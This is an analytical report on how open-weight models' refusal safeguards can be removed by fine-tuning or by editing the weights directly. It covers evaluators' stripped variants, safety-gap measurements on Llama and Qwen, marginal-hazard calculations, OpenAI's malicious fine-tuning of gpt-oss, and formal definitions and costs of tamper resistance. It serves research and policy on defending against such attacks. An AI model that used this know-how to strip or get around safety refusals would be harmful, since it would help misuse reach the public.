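# Tamper-resistant safeguards and the hazard of refusal-stripped model variants

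## Open-weight models, refusals and the stripped variants that evaluators make

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers who release such models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and some also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Either kind of safeguard is tamper-resistant to the extent that it is hard to undo while keeping the model useful. Evaluators test what models can do, and they include companies' own safety teams, government institutes and independent research groups. They often need a copy of the model without its refusals, which this report calls a stripped variant. Such a copy would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but how much danger it adds depends partly on how easily anyone could make one from the public release.

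### Weights, refusal training and filters

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts those numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, where the model gains most of its knowledge, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the network, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning a finished one can cost a tiny fraction of that, so someone who could never have built the model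 may still be able to change it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests during post-training. They show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing and penalise it for complying. This changes the weights until the model is likely to refuse requests of that kind. The model can learn to refuse without losing the knowledge it would need to answer.

Companies that serve a model from their own computers add further protections around it. A separate program may screen each request and answer, and the company can monitor accounts and close them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups: limits on what the model knows, training that shapes how it behaves, controls such as filters that constrain it from outside, and rules on who may use it. Releasing the weights defeats the last two and leaves only what the developer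 has built into the weights themselves. A filter, for example, is separate software, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out.

Those weights are open to tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations rather than writing clever prompts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. Release is also irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight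 model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

### Why evaluators remove refusals

A model that declines a question gives no information about whether it could have answered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss, in which the released model scored 0.0 on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to comply. After OpenAI trained the refusals out and trained the model further in biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions.

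Whether an evaluator needs a stripped variant depends on the test. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous ones, and the released model seldom refused those. Multiple-choice questions can avoid refusals altogether, since an evaluator can check which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, even if its actual reply would be a refusal. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot about factual knowledge from the safeguarded model. Refusals spoil the measurement when the test involves open-ended or multi-step work on plainly harmful tasks, which is closer to what an attacker would want.

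A safety evaluation is also unreliable if the model's refusals are only partly removed. In a March 2025 survey of company practice, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused. Bowen and colleagues ask for a stricter standard, under which the tested model complies with every request it is able to fulfil. A developer sometimes already has such a model from an earlier stage of training. If refusals and general skills were trained together, the developer has to deliberately make a helpful-only model, which is one not trained to refuse.

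Their main proposal is that companies report results from both before and after safeguards are added. Results without safeguards estimate what an adversary could get from the model once the refusals are removed, while results with safeguards show what a customer could get through the company's own service. A model with dangerous abilities and firm refusals might be fit for a monitored service but unfit for open release. A model with no dangerous abilities and weak refusals may be safe to release as it stands, though its weak refusals show that the developer's methods will not be adequate for a more capable successor.

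Bowen and colleagues tried this on four commercial models, using chemistry questions. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 showed similar knowledge, answering about 70 to 75% of multiple-choice questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous open-ended requests, and o1 with only 10 to 15%. If 60% accuracy counts as too dangerous, GPT-4o needs better refusals before any deployment, while the priority for o1 is to prevent theft of the weights and malicious fine-tuning. The compliance figures rest on 39 questions and the 60% threshold is arbitrary, so this example illustrates the reasoning but is not an assessment of the models.

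One objection to measuring refusals is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, and a model that cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards already provides one. Bowen and colleagues answer that measuring refusals helps in planning for later models. That is a fair point about strategy, but it concedes much of the objection for a single open release, where the decision depends almost entirely on the result without safeguards. Another objection is that tests set only a lower bound on ability, because a better prompt or tool may exist. This is a reason for wide safety margins, but not for preferring the safeguarded model's score, which is an even lower bound.

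The most important objection here is that producing a helpful-only model outside normal training creates another model that could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues note that theft is a particular risk for organisations that keep several versions of a model or keep the unprotected weights for research. They think restricted access and sound security practice can deal with this risk, but they don't estimate how well.

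European rules have moved towards testing without safeguards. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, counts the most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards as part of the "model" whose risks a company must assess. Outside evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that in practice outside evaluators often receive limited access and little time, and that the Code does not spell out what "appropriate" access means. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published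 the results of adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

### Four artefacts that are easy to confuse

"A model without safeguards" can mean several things, and they differ in what they contain that the released model lacks.

A refusal-stripped variant differs from the original open-weight model only in its compliance. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The knowledge was already in the public weights, so anyone who can download and modify them can make a rough equivalent. A company's helpful-only version of a closed model differs from the public service in much the same way, but outsiders don't have the weights they would need to make their own.

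A capability-trained variant has also been trained to be better at a dangerous task. Wallace and colleagues made versions of gpt-oss for biology and for cybersecurity to find the most that a well-equipped attacker might achieve. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Even so, the biology version scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records the company's conclusion that neither version reached its "High" risk threshold, and its decision not to release them. A variant like this has skills that the public model lacks. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice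 has. Someone who stole the variant would get those skills without doing that work or paying for the computing.

A model with restored knowledge starts as a released model that has gone through unlearning, which is training that tries to remove something a model has already learned. The evaluator tries to bring the knowledge back to test whether it was really removed. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning revived unlearned abilities, and other work in which researchers recovered supposedly removed information by altering a model's internal activations as it ran. The restored model can use knowledge that the released model does not display, but it may still refuse requests, and the evaluator may have to remove those refusals separately.

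Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. To measure the effect, a developer can train a second model in the same way on the unfiltered data and compare the two. This unfiltered twin is trained separately, whereas a refusal-stripped variant is a modified copy of the released model. The twin has knowledge that the released model never acquired, so removing the released model's refusals will not reproduce it. An attacker would have to obtain the missing material elsewhere and train the released model on it.

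Training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered is expensive because it requires pretraining, so evaluators sometimes compare existing models instead. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets, with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. With refusals removed, the two models performed about equally well in biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gain. But other differences between the models could have masked an effect of the filtering. Roughly halving the datasets is also a much weaker test of filtering than removing them entirely.

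### The Safety Gap Toolkit study

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the clearest measurement of what refusals cover up. Dombrowski and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3 models at five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and measured each before and after removing its refusals. The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to the models and have experts check the answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one would be a hazard in itself. So they measured two things separately. Accuracy came from multiple-choice questions on a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons, harmless in themselves. Compliance was the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answered instead of refusing, as judged by an automated grader. They called the product of the two "effective dangerous capabilities":

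effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this product for the stripped variant minus the same product for the released model. The table gives the biology results for variants stripped by fine-tuning, the only method that Dombrowski and colleagues managed to apply at every model size. The products and gaps are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, released / stripped | Compliance, released / stripped | Product, released / stripped | Safety gap |
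|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' accuracy. Meta's safety training had changed which questions the models would answer, but not what they knew. The stripped variants' score rose with each increase in size, while the released models' score stayed near zero except at 70 billion parameters, where the released model complied unusually often. The gap between stripped and released models therefore grew with size overall, but was narrower at 70 billion than at 8 billion. Someone testing only the released models would have seen almost no difference in danger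 between the smallest and the largest.

The growth came both from larger models knowing more and from fine-tuning making them more compliant than it made the small ones. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, which inflates the small models' scores proportionally more. Accuracy above chance nearly doubled, from 32 points at 1 billion parameters to 60 at 405 billion, so knowledge accounts for more of the growth than the raw product suggests.

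Fine-tuning a model to strip its refusals typically lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly, which needs no training, left quality almost unchanged and raised compliance with harmful requests to at least 98% in the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Training on harmless material alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance from almost zero to 86%.

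The gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, for a partly different reason. The smallest model already complied with about three quarters of the dangerous biology requests, so it had few refusals to remove. The largest complied with 21% as released and 98% after the direct edit.

The product is a proxy and may be too high, because it assumes that a model which picks the right letter on a harmless question would also answer a dangerous one correctly. Bowen and colleagues put open-ended chemistry questions to five Llama 3 models, with and without refusals. The stripped versions refused far less often, but the share of correct answers fell in three models, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Bowen and colleagues placed little trust in this measure because it relied on 39 questions and an imperfect grader. Still, the result is a reason to treat the safety gap as a measure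 of how much the refusals were holding back, and to be more cautious about treating it as a measure of harm.

These 2025 results come from models released in 2024, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a current stripped variant would answer. The Llama and Qwen models also had only ordinary safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues could not say how wide the gap would be in a model built to withstand fine-tuning, though they noted that early attempts at such defences had proved brittle.

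## How much hazard a stripped variant adds

A stripped variant adds hazard only to the extent that it gives someone a dangerous ability they would not otherwise have. Measuring this requires comparing the expected harm with and without the variant. People debating open-weight models call the difference marginal risk.

### Marginal risk and open releases

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can a web search, and two studies from early 2024 found that a language model did not significantly improve access to such information over the internet alone. Those studies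 tested models much weaker than today's, so their result may no longer hold, but it is still true that a dangerous answer adds marginal risk only if the person asking could not easily have found it elsewhere.

The framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes how much of that harm already occurs without open models and how well existing defences contain it, and presents the evidence that open models make it worse. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had raised the risk, but did not call them wrong.

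They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and no good defence seemed likely soon.

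The low cybersecurity rating now depends much more than it did in 2024 on the assumption that defenders will keep better access to the best tools. When Kapoor and colleagues made that assumption explicit in February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. By July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos, a closed system, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The assumption may still hold. Security researchers cited in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, thought that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws might still have an edge over attackers using open ones.

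The image example also shows that a version tailored for abuse can add harm of its own even when the original model is already public. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which could run on a phone. They still thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on the distribution of tailored versions, since a ready-made version lets people without expertise do what previously took skill.

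The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, used the same idea in its 2024 report on open weights. The *Background* chapter sets three conditions for a marginal risk. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed models, it must exceed the risk from other technologies and from smaller or more specialised AI models, and it must come from future releases, beyond what already-public weights pose. In the *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised the government not to restrict open weights.

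NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, a point that people who cite marginal risk sometimes leave out. It noted that most research on what open models can do uses models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. Testing a stripped variant before release is one way to get this evidence earlier, which is a large part of the case for making such variants.

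### The marginal hazard of a variant

Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA were both asking about the release of a model. An evaluator's variant needs a different baseline. To find the marginal risk of a release, an analyst compares a world in which the weights are public with one in which the developer keeps them. To find the marginal hazard of a variant, the analyst takes the public weights as given, along with every stripped copy that other people have made or could make, and asks what one more copy adds:

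marginal hazard of the variant = expected harm if it exists − expected harm if it does not

The hazard of releasing a model and the hazard added by an evaluator's refusal-stripped copy can move in opposite directions. If a developer releases a very capable model whose refusals are easy to remove, the release may be dangerous, but the evaluator's copy then adds almost nothing to what outsiders can make for themselves. If the developer finds a safeguard that outsiders cannot undo, the release becomes much safer, but outsiders could then get a stripped copy only from the evaluator, if the evaluator can still make one.

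The definition holds everything else fixed, including the developer's decision to release the model. It therefore leaves out any harm that the variant prevents, for instance by revealing that a model is too dangerous to publish, so a variant with a substantial marginal hazard may still be worth making. Kapoor and colleagues admit a similar gap in their framework, which has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against its risks.

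### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how the quantities fit together. Its numbers are illustrations and not estimates of anything.

Suppose one person wants a harmful model. Let p be the chance that they get one without the evaluator's variant, such as by stripping the public release themselves, downloading a copy that someone else has stripped, or using a different model. Let q be the chance that the evaluator's variant reaches them, and assume that the two events are independent. Let H be the expected harm if they have such a model, whatever its source.

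The person ends up with nothing only if both routes fail, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance that they get a harmful model is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals p + q − pq, and so:

total hazard = (p + q − pq)H

Without the variant, the total would be pH. Subtracting that leaves the variant's contribution:

marginal hazard = q(1 − p)H

The variant makes a difference only when it reaches the person and they would otherwise have had no harmful model. Dividing the marginal hazard by the total gives the variant's share:

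share of total hazard = q(1 − p) / (p + q − pq)

The table sets q, the chance that the variant gets out to this person, at 0.01, and lowers p to represent a better safeguard.

| Chance of another route (p) | Total without the variant | Variant adds | Total with the variant | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900H | 0.001H | 0.901H | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.100H | 0.009H | 0.109H | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.010H | 0.0099H | 0.0199H | 50% |

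The variant's share rises about 450-fold from the top row to the bottom row. Most of that increase comes from the total, which falls by a factor of 45. The harm the variant adds grows only about tenfold.

If p falls further, to 0.0001, the share reaches 99%, but the variant adds 0.009999H, hardly more than in the bottom row. As p approaches 0, the share approaches 100%, but the variant never adds more than qH, which here is 0.01H, because 1 − p cannot be greater than 1.

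Rearranging the total makes the effect of a better safeguard easier to see:

total hazard = qH + (1 − q)pH

A safeguard reduces the second term by lowering p. The total always falls when p falls, and with q at 0.01 the variant cancels only 1% of the improvement. However good the safeguard becomes, the total cannot drop below the first term, qH, unless the evaluator also makes a leak less likely.

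The variant's share of the total hazard is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard was worth building. Weakening the safeguard until p went back to 0.9 would cut that share from 50% to 0.1%, but the total hazard would be 45 times higher. An evaluator deciding how much to spend on security should look at the marginal hazard instead. Halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 prevents 0.0005H of expected harm when p is 0.9 and 0.00495H when p is 0.01, so the same precaution prevents about ten times as much harm once the public model is hard to convert.

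The share does help locate the remaining hazard. It reaches one half roughly when p equals q, so a variant accounts for most of that hazard only if a leak is more likely than all the other routes combined. No leak rate could make that happen when p is 0.9, but even quite good security might not prevent it when p is 0.001.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A group skilled enough to steal weights from a guarded laboratory could probably also strip a public model, so the variant would add less hazard than the formula gives. A leak to the open internet would also reach people who could not have stripped a model themselves, and for them the added hazard would be close to the full qH, which remains the ceiling in both cases.

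### How easily people can get a stripped model today

For ordinary open-weight models, p is high for anyone who can follow instructions and use a download site. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models when NPR reported on them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These are models whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights directly. The term excludes models stripped by other methods, which were less numerous on the site according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The number of distinct models is probably smaller than the number of listings, because one popular release can lead to many listings.

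Stripped variants have also become cheap to make. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to need a senior data scientist, but now anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Automated software can finish in a few minutes. A laptop like that can handle only small models, so his estimate doesn't cover the largest and most capable releases, but someone who wants one of those can look for a copy that another person has already stripped. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, thinks refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model. Its article *Guardrails Under Test* also reports that some requests don't require a stripped variant, because in a pilot benchmark almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity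 while the models' safeguards were still in place.

Much less is known about what people do with these models, because they run on private machines where developers can't monitor them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a systematic study of uncensored language models, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on them. It also describes how hard these models are to identify among the many open models online. NPR's examples are anecdotal and include both a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing and legitimate uses such as cybersecurity research. The supply figures are therefore good evidence that p is high but provide little evidence about H.

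Developers have done little to reduce p. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight leading companies protected their models from fine-tuning. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of these releases: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1, DeepSeek's models, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The institute did not count the removal of some biology data from gpt-oss's training set, which had brought no measurable benefit.

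The institute's 2026 index still includes protection from fine-tuning among its measures, and the French developer Mistral came last of nine companies overall. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the approach penalises open-source work, because businesses that use its open models can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable answer for those businesses, but it does not address users who want no controls.

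How much harm a stripped open model could do depends on its ability, and so partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. Figures that Amazon (2026) published on December 1 with its open-weight model Ergo suggest that the gap varies greatly by task. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of every closed model in the comparison. On a test of scientific computing tasks it scored 35.7, about half the 70.2 that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored. On Amazon's own test of very long software tasks, Ergo led the open models with 20.5, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. On all three tests, the best open model beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Amazon's comparison, which also covers Mistral Large 4, measures ability in coding, science and office work, not whether a model's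 refusals survive tampering, so it bears on H and not on p.

The gap is important for helpful-only versions of closed models, because they do not fit the simple calculation. It assumes that the variant and the alternatives are equally harmful. A helpful-only copy of a leading closed model may be able to do things that no stripped open model can, so it adds harm even for someone who already has an open one. If the copy brings expected harm H′ and the alternatives bring a smaller H, the marginal hazard becomes:

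marginal hazard = q(H′ − pH)

If H′ is twice H, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.01 as in the top row of the table, the variant adds 0.011H, eleven times as much as before. The many stripped open models already available are therefore good evidence that one more of the same kind is nearly harmless, but much weaker evidence that a stripped copy of a better model is. The same formula applies to an open model that an evaluator has trained to be more dangerous.

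### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI considered marginal risk when it decided to release gpt-oss in August 2025. It asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger of the two gpt-oss models to reach its "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues explain that the comparison with existing technology mattered more than in OpenAI's earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are public. The "High" level is also partly a comparison, since a model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they would have had without it.

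Wallace and colleagues compared maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" risk. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to represent what an attacker might extract from the closed service with clever prompting. The fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two performed about equally on average on four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was less dangerous.

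The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the released model had never refused these tests. Most failures came from a lack of general competence. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues projected that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that when searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

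Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss maliciously fine-tuned for biology with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest, though usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory know-how, did slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and was within the margin of error of all three on open-ended questions about biological threats. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. It clearly outperformed the other models on a new troubleshooting test, but so did gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

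Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so they compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary case for the others. This probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, which strengthens the reassuring conclusion about marginal risk. The conclusion about absolute risk is weaker because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. A determined attacker might have got further. Some scores also had margins of error several points wide.

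Wallace and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much hazard their fine-tuned copies added, although they did not address that question themselves. Someone who stole the cybersecurity copy would have gained almost nothing over the freely downloadable model, because the extra training had barely improved it. The biology copy would have been more useful to a thief, because outsiders could not easily reproduce its extra training. It therefore added more hazard than a copy with only its refusals removed, although its small lead over other open models suggests that the added hazard was still modest in 2025.

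Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last open release, a series of small steps could carry open models to "High" or beyond without any one release standing out. This is the danger behind NTIA's remark about equally unsafe systems. Marginal analysis cannot detect it because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so detecting it requires an absolute limit on what an acceptable release can do.

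*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made on the day of release is not enough to determine how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further. It proposes triggers that would require a new comparison. It also finds that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, a criticism Kapoor and colleagues made two years earlier.

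A result close to o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but closed models have since advanced. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the first half of 2026 the leading ones had crossed thresholds that their developers considered too consequential for release without robust restrictions, and open models follow within months. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that developers would probably need new approaches to keep releasing weights safely, including ways to stop users from tuning a model towards particular tasks.

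## What it means for a safeguard to resist tampering

Enough training can undo any safeguard in a released model, so tamper resistance is a matter of how much effort that takes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares this with the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant likewise means little unless it specifies an attacker, a set of tools and an amount of effort.

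That effort is the conversion cost: the money, computing, data, skill and time that someone needs to turn the released model into a harmful one. A safeguard lowers p, the chance that a person gets a harmful model without the evaluator's variant, only if the conversion cost exceeds that person's resources. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that this cost has an upper limit, because nobody would spend more on converting a model than on training an equivalent one from scratch. The actual limit may be lower, because much of what pretraining covers is irrelevant to any particular misuse.

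### The attacker and the capability floor

A threat model states what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. The usual one for open-weight models grants the attacker broad powers. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing models under tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can read and change every weight and internal activation. The developer cannot step in after release. The attacker's budget is limited, but could be anywhere from the price of a laptop to the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues imagined in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

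Qi and colleagues distinguish deliberate tampering from accidental damage, in which a user adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. A defence that prevents such accidents is worth having, but its success is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who studies it and chooses a method to defeat it.

The attacker also wants a model that still works. Heavy training against refusals can leave a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its knowledge. Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack that made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as compliant as possible, regardless of side effects, and the one they found cut its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks dangerous if the tester counts only refusals, but its answers would be of little use to someone trying to cause harm. Hossain and colleagues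 therefore count an attack as successful only if it lowers the general test score by no more than 10% of its original value.

This capability floor is a convention, and attackers might tolerate a larger loss. Relaxing the limit to 20% did allow more harmful answers. A general test can also miss damage to the particular skill an attacker needs, although when scores on this one fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually did too. The harmfulness score depends on how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so a wrong answer can still score highly.

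### A formal definition

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance as the time an attack takes to reach its goal. The definition relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are far from those the attacker wants and falls as training brings them closer. Let θ be the released weights, A an attack, L the loss on the attacker's examples and ε a threshold that the analyst chooses. Then:

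τ(θ; A) = the smallest number of updates after which the expected value of L is at or below ε

An update is one adjustment of the weights. The attack A must be fully specified, including which weights it trains, the rule it uses to update them and any randomness involved. If the loss never falls to ε, τ is infinite.

A guarantee is a number B that τ cannot fall below. It may cover one attack or a whole family of them:

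one attack: B ≤ τ(θ; A)

a family: B ≤ the smallest τ(θ; A) for any attack A in the family

Suppose three attacks on the same model need 10,000, 400 and 25 updates to break its safeguard. A developer could truthfully guarantee 10,000 updates against the first attack, but only 25 against all three. Adding a fourth attack could lower that figure but not raise it.

Experiments can therefore disprove a guarantee but cannot establish one. If an attack succeeds after 400 updates, the model's resistance is at most 400 updates, but if an attack fails after 10,000, a different one might still succeed with fewer. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical argument, and such arguments are hard to find. Rosati and colleagues prove that measuring how much information about a dangerous subject remains in a released model cannot provide a general lower bound, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control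 for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out fundamental limits on guarantees that depend on slowing an attacker's training.

The definition counts only updates, so a guarantee about compute must also include any compute the attacker uses to prepare the weights before training. It also permits attacks that wreck the model, unless the analyst excludes those that reduce its general ability by more than a fixed amount. And ε is only a proxy, because a low loss on a set of examples does not mean that the model can help someone build a weapon, and safeguards seldom break at a clear point.

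### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers usually report resistance in training steps, also called updates. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights. The number of steps is a poor measure of the compute required unless the reader also knows the batch size and model size.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights, using 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A rented processor performs 200 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A new defence makes the attack take ten times as many steps.

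| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 500 | 5,000 |
| Tokens | 30 million | 300 million |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
| Processor time | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost | $5 | $50 |

Making a safeguard take ten times as many training steps to remove would be a notable research result, but it would stop almost nobody who had a use for the model. The attacker might not need more skill or more data, since training can reuse the same examples. Casper and colleagues make the same point about real defences, noting that an attack of thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

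The same 5,000 steps would cost about $5,000 on a model a hundred times larger. It is unclear whether a larger model would need the same number of steps. The forum essay's author knew of no published measurements of how resistance changes with size, but suspected that large models might need fewer steps because they learn more from each example.

The cost of undoing a safeguard also falls over time. The essay cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, each year, computing performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold. For a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 to undo in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today if only hardware improves, and about $740,000 if both trends continue and apply in full. The second figure is probably too high for a model already released,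 because better ways of training new models may not make an old one equally cheap to alter. They do lower the ceiling on the cost of getting around a safeguard, since they make it cheaper to train a model from scratch.

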